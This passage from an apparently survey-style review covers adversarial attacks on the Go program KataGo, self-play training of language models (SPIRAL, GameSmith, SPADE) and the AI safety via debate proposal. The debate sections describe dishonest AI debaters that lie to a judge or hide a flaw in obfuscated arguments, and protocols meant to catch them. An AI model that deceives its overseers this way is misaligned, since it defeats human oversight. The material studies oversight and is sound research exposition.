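**Practice positions.** By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year, and online players had contributed new examples. Tseng and colleagues still found a cyclic attack that worked, along with an unrelated "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data, but another adversary then beat the May 2024 network with a larger ring of stones.

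**Repeated rounds.** This defence comes closest to training an attacker and a defender together. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The adversary then trained against the hardened KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries if it had a moderate amount of search. There was always another attack, but KataGo kept its old defences, partly because its training data still included games from every round. In the example with two sites and one guard, by contrast, each patch reopened an old weakness.

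The adversaries differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. To a human player these are minor variations, and the same simple defence works against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to handle each variation more or less separately. Its weakness therefore comes partly from a shortage of examples and partly from generalising poorly from the examples it gets.

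The extra robustness also came with weaker normal play. The original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits. Practice positions weakened normal play less because they made up well under 1% of the training games. The repeated rounds may have given more protection against attacks that use a lot of compute, since the last adversary needed more compute than the one that beat the May 2024 network and still won less often. But the two defended programs used different networks and faced different adversaries, so this is not a clean comparison between stored attacks and an attacker that learns.

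KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small local patches of the board. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

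The 467% in the table overstates the compute this attack took. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the adversary's total includes all the training it took to beat KataGo. The further training took about 410 GPU-days. The experiment shows that the convolutional design is not the sole cause, but it can't show whether the fault lies in self-play or in neural networks more generally. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause and do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

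### Would more of the same close the gap?

More search helps. The "atari" adversary, named for leaving many stones one move from capture, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The gift attack also becomes less effective with more search, because the mistake is only a few moves deep. Large rings are harder to counter because the search has to reach the capture, and until then it relies on a network that rates the position as safe. Increasing the search from 4,096 to 10 million visits reduced the original adversary's win rate by only about 25 percentage points, and each move took over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

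The evidence that more training would protect KataGo is also mixed. The 2022 network lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits to an adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, while the December 2023 network lost 65% to one trained for 4,476, and the May 2024 network lost 75% to one trained for 3,671. The attacks on the two later networks thus took more compute and won less often than the attack on the 2022 network. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more adversarial training would make attacks on KataGo require a prohibitive amount of compute. But the five months of training between the two later networks, which included the latest attacks, did not make KataGo any harder to beat by this measure. The adversaries trained on different schedules, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they give little reason to expect the problem to disappear soon.

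A wider population of opponents addresses the cause more directly, because it would include players that do not share KataGo's blind spots. Both papers suggest methods such as AlphaStar's league and PSRO. The nine rounds were a narrow version of this, because each adversary started from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters kept starting afresh. However, the "atari" adversary started from an early network that did not use rings and still found a ring attack.

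The compute required is another obstacle. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. The nine adversaries took an average of roughly 570 GPU-days each, so a hundred would take about 57,000, more than all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. Methods that find attacks with less compute might change this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might cover the space of attacks, since KataGo needed relatively little compute to learn to resist any particular one. But testing against a collection can only show that old attacks fail, so someone must still train a new adversary to see whether the defence generalises. Defences for language models likewise need to be tested with new adaptive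 attacks.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since these attacks. The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The project released new transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. According to KataGo's log, they are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, but the log includes no test against newly trained adversaries. The change of architecture alone is not reassuring, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness. They also cite a network that combined the old and new architectures, which was more robust on cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

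KataGo's strength is much better documented. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported. He had studied the program for months and received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reported that he said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. Accounts of his wins describe careful territorial play and a successful fight in the centre, with no sign of the cyclic attack. Pelrine had used that attack to beat an earlier version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

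KataGo's public ratings can't show whether Pelrine's method would still work. They come from games between KataGo's own networks, which are likely to share many weaknesses. The ratings could rise for years without revealing one that all the networks have.

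## SPIRAL and GameSmith: language models that learn to reason by playing games

AlphaStar and KataGo each learned to win a single game. Some researchers hope that competition can also teach skills that are useful elsewhere. An early test was OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. In a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls, hiders received a reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders learned to shut themselves in behind boxes. The seekers then used ramps to climb over the barricades, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. Next the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, until the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well. The agents received no reward for using tools, but each new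 skill was useful because of something the other team had just learned.

Baker and colleagues compared competition with curiosity, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which produced less purposeful behaviour in the same world. They then trained both kinds of agent on five new tasks, along with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tasks that involved locking boxes or arranging them to a plan. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at counting objects. They were also slightly slower to learn to build a shelter, although hiders had already built shelters in the game.

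### One model in both seats

In June 2025, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to language models with SPIRAL, in which one model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions it had not practised. Kuhn poker is a simplified poker game with a three-card deck. Each player stakes one chip, receives one card, and can then bet one more chip or fold. In the negotiation game, the players hold goods that they value differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value through trade wins.

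At each turn, the model reads the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. The same model plays both sides, with an instruction saying which player it is, so its opponent improves as it does. The reward at the end of the game applies to everything the player wrote, including the reasoning. For example, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet is certain to lose two chips by calling and one by folding. Nobody tells the model to compare these amounts, but a model that does will lose less often through bad calls. The hope is that the habit of working through the cases carries over to other problems.

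### Why each seat needs its own baseline

Training strengthens outputs that do better than expected and weakens those that do worse. The expected result is called the baseline, and the difference between the actual result and the baseline is the advantage. SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline b for each game G and each seat p. After a game in which that seat receives reward R, it applies

b(G,p) ← 0.95 · b(G,p) + 0.05 · R(p)

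A(G,p) = R(p) − b(G,p),

where A is the advantage. Liu and colleagues call this role-conditioned advantage estimation, or RAE.

A single baseline for both seats would be useless here. The rewards in a zero-sum game cancel, so their average over the two seats is always 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. Suppose the player who moves first wins 70% of games and there are no draws. The first seat's average reward is then 0.4 and the second's is −0.4:

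| Seat and result | Advantage with one shared baseline | Advantage with a baseline per seat |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 1 | 0.6 |
| First player loses | −1 | −1.4 |
| Second player wins | 1 | 1.4 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.6 |

With the shared baseline, training on average strengthens whatever the first player wrote and weakens whatever the second player wrote, however well each played. These errors average out over enough games, so they don't bias learning. But each update uses only 128 samples, and the noise can do a lot of damage before then.

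In the experiment without RAE, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it would answer with just a move, such as "bet". Its average mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The model was still playing against a copy of itself, so an evenly matched opponent was not enough to teach reasoning.

### From poker to mathematics

With RAE, SPIRAL improved every model that Liu and colleagues tried. They compared it with supervised training, in which the model imitated 25,000 winning game records from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that had played against itself. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

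| Model | Before training | Imitating the larger model's games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play produced a higher average score than imitation for all five models, and it didn't need a larger model to learn from. Training on poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to an average of 43.4, and adding the other two games raised that by only about a point.

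The gains were much larger for the three base models, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, than for the two models with further training. A base model may be able to solve a problem but still ramble, stop early or fail to state a final answer, so almost any training that makes it reason in an orderly way will raise its score. Liu and colleagues also tested models on a simple dice game that none of the models had practised. Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash before training and 97.6% after training on tic-tac-toe alone. Tic-tac-toe teaches nothing about dice, so the model had probably learned to read the rules and submit legal moves.

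Liu and colleagues also looked for reasoning habits that carried over from the games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. Late in training, the model reasoned case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These results fit their account of transfer, but people and models have long solved mathematics problems case by case, so we can't tell from the labels whether the model learned the habit from poker.

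Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the result in *STRATAGEM* and failed. They ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base and scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, while the untrained model scored 50%. In the original experiment, SPIRAL raised the score from 42.4% to 61.6%. The five-point drop may be only a handful of problems on such a small test, and the repeat probably used much less computation. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours for their training, compared with roughly 200 on faster chips for the original. Still, the failure is a reason not to expect a ten-point gain.

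### Training against opponents that do not learn

Liu and colleagues attribute SPIRAL's success to an opponent that keeps improving. To test this, they trained the same model against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. The model improved at first against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, then levelled off with smaller gains than it made through self-play.

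This is the paper's best evidence that the opponent matters, but the explanation is less convincing. Liu and colleagues think the model exploited weaknesses in the fixed opponent, Gemini, instead of learning to reason. The model's win rate rose from 0% at step 16, when Gemini was far too strong to learn from, to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. By step 384 Gemini was close to an ideal match, since the chance of winning times the chance of losing was 0.23, compared with a maximum of 0.25. So the model had not outgrown Gemini. It may have learned to beat a few of Gemini's habits, but a win rate of 62.5% doesn't show this.

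The self-play win rates are even weaker evidence. The model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the challenge kept growing, but a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games.

A more informative comparison would use several fixed opponents, from weak to strong, and introduce each one when the model was ready for it. If that worked as well as self-play, the benefit would come from the gradual increase in difficulty, and a learning opponent would just be a convenient way to produce it.

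### Games written by a language model

Because three small games can teach only so much, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, had GPT-5 write new ones. The new games are built from three templates, one for each SPIRAL game: placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards, and trading goods. The template's fixed code controls what each player can see and ensures that the rewards sum to zero. GPT-5 first writes the rules in English and then fills in a few missing functions, such as those that determine which moves are legal and who has won. In one of the new grid games, both players place the same mark and whoever completes a line loses. In one card game, the hand closest to a target sum without going over it wins.

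A program can determine the winner in Go without error if it applies the right rules. Here a language model writes part of the program that judges the game, and could easily get it wrong. Li and colleagues therefore gave the English rules to a second model, Qwen3-32B, which wrote its own version without seeing the first. They then played the same moves in both versions, from the same 60 random starting points, and rejected the game if any final reward differed.

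To test their checks, Li and colleagues put known faults into the three original games and ran every check on the 30 broken versions. The checks caught all 30, but only the comparison with the second implementation caught the three versions that swapped the winner and loser. Those three passed every other check because the rewards still summed to zero and every game still ended properly. But the comparison can't catch a mistake that both models make. Li and colleagues also read ten accepted games by hand and found that eight followed their rules exactly. Of the other two, one added an ending that the rules had left open, and one rounded scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

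GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 of them entered the collection. Together with the three SPIRAL games, these made 29 families. Li and colleagues expanded the families into 336 variants, of which 163 change the rules or the size of the game. The other 173 change only how the game appears in text, for example by using different symbols on the board.

So many variants cause trouble for RAE, which needs to see a game often before its baseline means much. GameSmith replaces it with an estimator called CRAB. It plays each sampled variant five times per update and gives each game the baseline

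b = (K · y + κ · m) / (K + κ).

Here y is the average result of the other K games in the same seat of the same variant, and m is a prediction based on the variant's rules, size and seat and on earlier results across the whole collection. Li and colleagues set both κ and K to 4, so the two estimates count equally. For example, if the other four games average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also subtracts half the estimated value of the current position, so a move earns less credit for a win if the position was already good.

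### Where GameSmith's gains came from

GameSmith trains a model in two stages. In the first, called distillation, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself and the smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model plays against itself and learns from the results. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average scores over 13 benchmarks were:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
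| Imitation of the teacher's moves, without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitation on the three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Imitation on problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitation on GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| SPIRAL games: imitation, then self-play with RAE | 62.5 |
| GameSmith's games: imitation, then self-play with RAE | 62.7 |
| GameSmith's games: imitation, then self-play with CRAB | 64.9 |

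The full procedure added 19.4 points, and 17.0 of them (88%) came before the student model had competed. Until then, the student had only copied what the teacher wrote, although the positions in the teacher's records came from games the teacher had played against itself.

Most of those 17 points don't depend on games either. With the same amount of training text, the same teacher's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems raised the score to 60.8, and GameSmith's games raised it 1.7 points more. This is still a respectable result for the games, because the other problems came from eight datasets with known answers and 43% of them were competition mathematics, yet the model trained on GameSmith's games scored higher on mathematics, at 45.7 to 40.6. With Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 instead, training on the non-game problems gave an overall score 5.8 points higher than training on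 the games.

When Li and colleagues kept the same games and moves but deleted the reasoning, the student's score dropped to 28.8 and it began to answer benchmark questions immediately, without thinking. This shows that the student had been learning from the larger model's reasoning, which good moves alone could not replace.

Self-play with CRAB then added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B-0414. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of self-play, because Li and colleagues chose among seven saved versions of each self-play run but used the final version of each distilled model. The gain for Qwen3-4B-Base is probably still real, since its score with CRAB was above the starting score at every version they tested. With RAE, on the same games and against the same kind of opponent, the gain was 0.2 points, and the score was below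 its starting point for most of the run.

Self-play also used much more computing time. The twelve self-play runs took about 9,100 GPU-hours, or 760 each, while the sixteen distillation runs took about 360, or 23 each. These averages cover the same four models, though the distillation figure may leave out the time spent generating the teacher's games. A developer who already has a strong teacher would get far more from distillation per GPU-hour. Self-play makes more sense when no better teacher exists, as with frontier models, but none of these experiments used a frontier model.

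Self-play didn't turn the model into a strong player either. Li and colleagues had it play best-of-three series against the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, in variants it had not trained on. It won 39.7% after distillation and 42.5% after self-play.

### Gains without an opponent

SPIRAL and GameSmith report different gains from imitation on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. In SPIRAL, imitating the larger model's games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score only from 73.4% to 74.2%, although it added between 4 and 11 points on the other five mathematics tests. In GameSmith, the same model imitated the same teacher on the same three games, and its score rose from 63.2% to 73.4%. The trained models scored within a point of each other, so almost all of the difference comes from the untrained model's score. The two teams probably prompted or graded it differently. If the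 testing method alone can change a base model's score by ten points, a gain of that size after training is weak evidence that the model learned to reason better.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that certain Qwen models got substantially better at mathematics after training with random rewards, while Llama models mostly did not. The training probably brought out a useful habit that the Qwen models already had. Most of the evidence from SPIRAL and GameSmith also comes from Qwen models, so their gains may have the same cause. Two of SPIRAL's results count against this. Octothinker, which is not a Qwen model, gained 8.0 points, and training against a random opponent led to a collapse instead of an improvement. But a random opponent also changes which positions come up and makes winning too easy. A better test would keep self-play unchanged and choose the winner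 by coin toss.

Training on games can also help without an opponent. Liu and colleagues cite *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), in which a model trained alone on visual games and improved at mathematics it had not practised. Transfer from a game therefore doesn't prove that competition caused it. The result also doesn't show that solo games work as well as competitive ones, because the models and games were different.

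Two other projects are often cited as support for competitive play. In SPAG, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on Adversarial Taboo, a game in which one player tries to make the other unknowingly say a secret word, while the other tries to guess it. MARSHAL, by Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), used self-play over several turns, like SPIRAL. Li and colleagues count both SPAG and MARSHAL among the work that found transfer to reasoning, and report that MARSHAL, like SPIRAL, identified the supply of games as its main limit. These results make it more credible that games are useful training material, but they do little to separate the effect of the opponent from that of the extra practice.

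Feng and colleagues doubt that winning is even the right thing to reward. A poker player can win by remembering that a king beats a queen, which is no help in algebra. They had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game, and changed SPIRAL's advantage A to

A′ = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ.

The grade φ runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the reasoning uses general methods, such as listing cases, so a win by rote counts for little. The grade ψ runs from −1 to 1 and rewards reasoning that deepens over the course of the game. The trained model scored 60% on AMC-23, compared with 45% for their run of SPIRAL. This result supports their criticism, but the grades come from GPT-4, a stronger model, and the improvement may owe more to GPT-4 than to the game. Using GPT-4 as a grader also gives up one of the attractions of game play, a judge that can't be swayed by persuasive writing.

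Models can compete over the reasoning itself. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model solve mathematics problems and then face a critic. The critic pointed to a real error if the answer was wrong, and invented one to try to change the model's mind if it was right. The model didn't know which kind of critic it had. After two rounds of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 55.4% to 57.6% in the first round, then fell to 56.1% in the second.

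The gain is small and has several possible causes. The solver trained with both an opponent and a helper, and a program checked every answer against the known solution. A third of the solver's training examples were its own correct first attempts, which it could have collected without a critic. Wang and colleagues argue that Llama had already been trained this way, so the rest of the gain must come from the game. Their argument is fair, but training once more on those first attempts alone would have settled the question.

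### An opponent that sets the tasks

The original argument for self-play was that an opponent who is also learning keeps making the task harder. Small games limit this, because a better opponent no longer makes a game harder once there is nothing left to learn in it. Two good players of tic-tac-toe, for example, always draw. During self-play on SPIRAL's three games, the four models in the GameSmith experiments drew about 7% to 13% of games at the start and 25% to 31% at the end. On GameSmith's larger collection, the share of draws at the end was 5% to 15%.

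Another approach is to let the opponent invent the task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have one model act as both a designer, which writes small interactive programs, and a solver, which tries to complete them. If the designer were a pure adversary, it could win by writing impossible tasks. If it shared the solver's reward, it could make the tasks trivial. SPADE avoids both by having the designer write a hint for each task. The designer earns

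solver's average score with the hint − solver's average score without it.

A task earns nothing if it is impossible even with the hint or easy without it. One task that the solver completed 30% of the time alone and 65% of the time with the hint earned 0.35. In practice, this term makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of its attempts. Because the designer loses reward when the solver wins too rarely, the two compete only partly and the game is not zero-sum.

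With a model of 30 billion parameters, SPADE reached an average of 58.3 on eight benchmarks. The untrained model scored 50.2, and training on the better of two fixed collections of tasks gave 53.0. For the two smaller models, SPADE's lead over the fixed collection was less than two points, and the SPADE-trained models scored lower on both competition mathematics tests. Most of the advantage came from procedural puzzles, which resemble the tasks the designer writes. These results are better evidence for adapting the difficulty than for opposition, since the reward favours tasks of medium difficulty and penalises the designer for defeating the solver every time.

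SPADE also depends on material from outside the contest. Before writing each task, the designer reads passages from a large collection of mathematics and science documents. Without them, its tasks became nearly identical, and a measure of variety that runs up to 1 fell from 0.68 to 0.04. An untrained designer that had the documents scored 0.70. The variety therefore came from the documents, and training mainly helped the designer judge how hard to make the tasks.

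## Debate before a judge: the proposal and its tests

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems be trained to argue against each other before a human judge. Debate is meant for questions that no program can settle, unlike the question of who won a game of Go, and whose answers a person can't easily check.

Developers often train language models by having people rate the models' answers, but this fails when an answer is so complicated that the rater misses its flaws. A second system could point out the flaws, but it might also invent some. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to respond, which makes the exchange a debate.

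### The rules and the bet behind them

Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and chooses the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. Developers need the debate only for training, and afterwards they can ask an agent a question and take its opening answer.

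Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists all the advantages of Bali and Alaska, because each picks the line of argument most likely to win. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, since Bali was evidently enough to beat Alaska.

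The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar can expect its opponent to expose the lie, and at equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings. They also note that training might cycle, because agents that learn to be honest could forget how to answer lies and then lose to a liar.

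Part of their optimism came from self-play in Go. A novice can't judge a single move by AlphaZero, but can watch a second copy reply, follow the game to the end and count the score. The analogy is less reassuring given KataGo's weakness in positions that rarely arise in self-play. A debater trained by self-play could likewise be unable to rebut a lie that its training partner never tried.

### A thousand entries and one receipt

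Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries. The proposer says they add up to $51,300, and the critic disagrees. The judge has time to check one entry against its receipt.

The proposer must first give a total for each half of the ledger, and the two must add up to $51,300. Say it gives $25,600 and $25,700. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and the critic names a wrong one. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. The dispute shrinks from 1,024 entries to 512, then 256, and after ten halvings to a single entry, which the proposer claims is $150. The judge looks at the receipt, which shows $50, and the critic wins.

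The judge has checked ten additions and read one receipt. If only one entry is wrong, a judge who picked a receipt at random would have one chance in 1,024 of finding it. An honest proposer will pass this check, because all its subtotals are true and the last entry will match its receipt whichever halves the critic picks. But the critic has to know at each step which half is wrong, so it must be able to add up the entries itself.

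Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below a huge number. They state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

If a single agent can give this judge evidence, the judge can settle any problem in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. For example, the factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to multiply. If two agents debate optimally, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on turns. PSPACE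 contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

The additional power comes from the opponent's replies. A single agent can establish

∃x H(q, x),

which means that there is some evidence x that makes the judge say yes to question q. In a debate with one statement each, the proposer wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that it has a statement x that survives every possible reply y. Further rounds add further layers. The transcript shows only one exchange, but if both debaters have chosen their best moves, it is evidence about all the exchanges they could have had.

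Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge is a program that makes no mistakes.

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This shows that opposed agents can help a limited judge, but the conditions were easy because a debater could choose misleading pixels but could not make them up. Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if the evidence the agents reveal can't be a lie.

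### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the critic knows that an argument is false but can't say where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number x that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time.

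A dishonest proposer claims that x is prime. It splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the critic can't tell which, so it has to guess a range to challenge. The proposer then splits that range again. After enough rounds, the judge will almost certainly be looking at a range with no factor in it, and the proposer wins even though both debaters know that x is not prime.

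A critic who had to guess in the ledger dispute would win one debate in 1,024. In general, if each claim has q parts and the debate lasts d rounds, a guessing critic needs about q^d debates to catch one flaw, so training would hardly reward honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

An earlier protocol from 2024 avoided the problem by making the proposer write out its whole argument. For a software change, this would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance. The protocol loses the main advantage of the ledger procedure, that debaters go into detail only where they disagree.

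### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Prover-estimator debate gives the critic an easier job. The proposer, called the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

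Each round compares the estimator's new probabilities with the one it gave for the larger claim in the round before. In the last round, the comparison is with a human judgment. The prover gains from a discrepancy only if it correctly named the direction of the error. The possible reward grows each round, so an honest prover that catches an estimator's error in a late round more than recovers its earlier losses.

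Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to guess too, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point. A prover therefore gains very little from an argument that neither side can follow.

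Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own on average against any prover, with computing power not too far above the prover's, if the number of subclaims is small. Their bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong.

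An honest prover can win only if it can answer every question its argument raises and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ · ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning this would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, the errors can be correlated so that exactly a quarter of these studies are wrong every time. The conclusion then always fails, which gives ρ = 4.

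The ledger argument is as unstable as an argument with two parts can be, with ρ = 2 at every halving, because a total is right only if both half totals are right. If a prover has only unstable arguments, it loses even when its conclusion is true. This makes the protocol less useful, but doesn't cause it to accept false conclusions. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those separately. Stability was difficult to define correctly, which led to an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. The July 2026 revision corrects it.

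### How many human judgments debate needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The proposer answers each subclaim. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

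Suppose the proposer says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, when in fact most do not. At least a quarter of the papers it lists as supportive must then be false examples, so a paper drawn at random from the list has at least that chance of being one. If the proposer had instead said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false example could remove the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. The new protocol rejects this second kind of argument.

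With d levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For three levels and ρ = 4 this bound is 1/64, so about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, give a 95% chance of catching the false claim. If every claim has 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. The critic never needs to know which subclaim is false.

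Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use far fewer than ρ^d queries if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for it. For the ledger, ρ^d is 2^10, or 1,024 queries, which is no better than reading every receipt.

This seems at first to contradict *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which found that a judge needs to read very little. In that paper's method, the proposer writes down every step of a calculation and the critic points to one wrong step. For the ledger, the proposer would write out all 1,023 additions. The judge would read the position of the disputed one, which takes ten bits, and then check that sum. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a calculation with s elementary steps. The paper puts the number at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

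The two results count different work. The figure of 20 counts only the bits the judge reads, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows where the flaw is. Li and colleagues count the queries of the critic and the judge together. Debate can save the judge a great deal of time if the critic can find the error, but otherwise somebody still has to search for it. Reading a bit may also be much easier than assessing a disputed scientific claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models can get close to that figure of 20.

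A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can still reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

### Consultancy, the one-sided comparison

Researchers usually test whether debate helps a judge by comparing it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge decides whether to accept it. In many experiments, the researchers choose the answer and make it false half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer, which makes open consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat.

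The following experiments used models that had not been trained to debate through rewards. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see, and debate beat consultancy. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. The gains were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters giving the judge hidden evidence, rather than from the judge checking arguments better.

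### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see everything. A proposer gave a solution to a problem, and a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with it. Both then made two rounds of statements, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In open consultancy, the comparison condition, the same proposer defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so a program could check every verdict.

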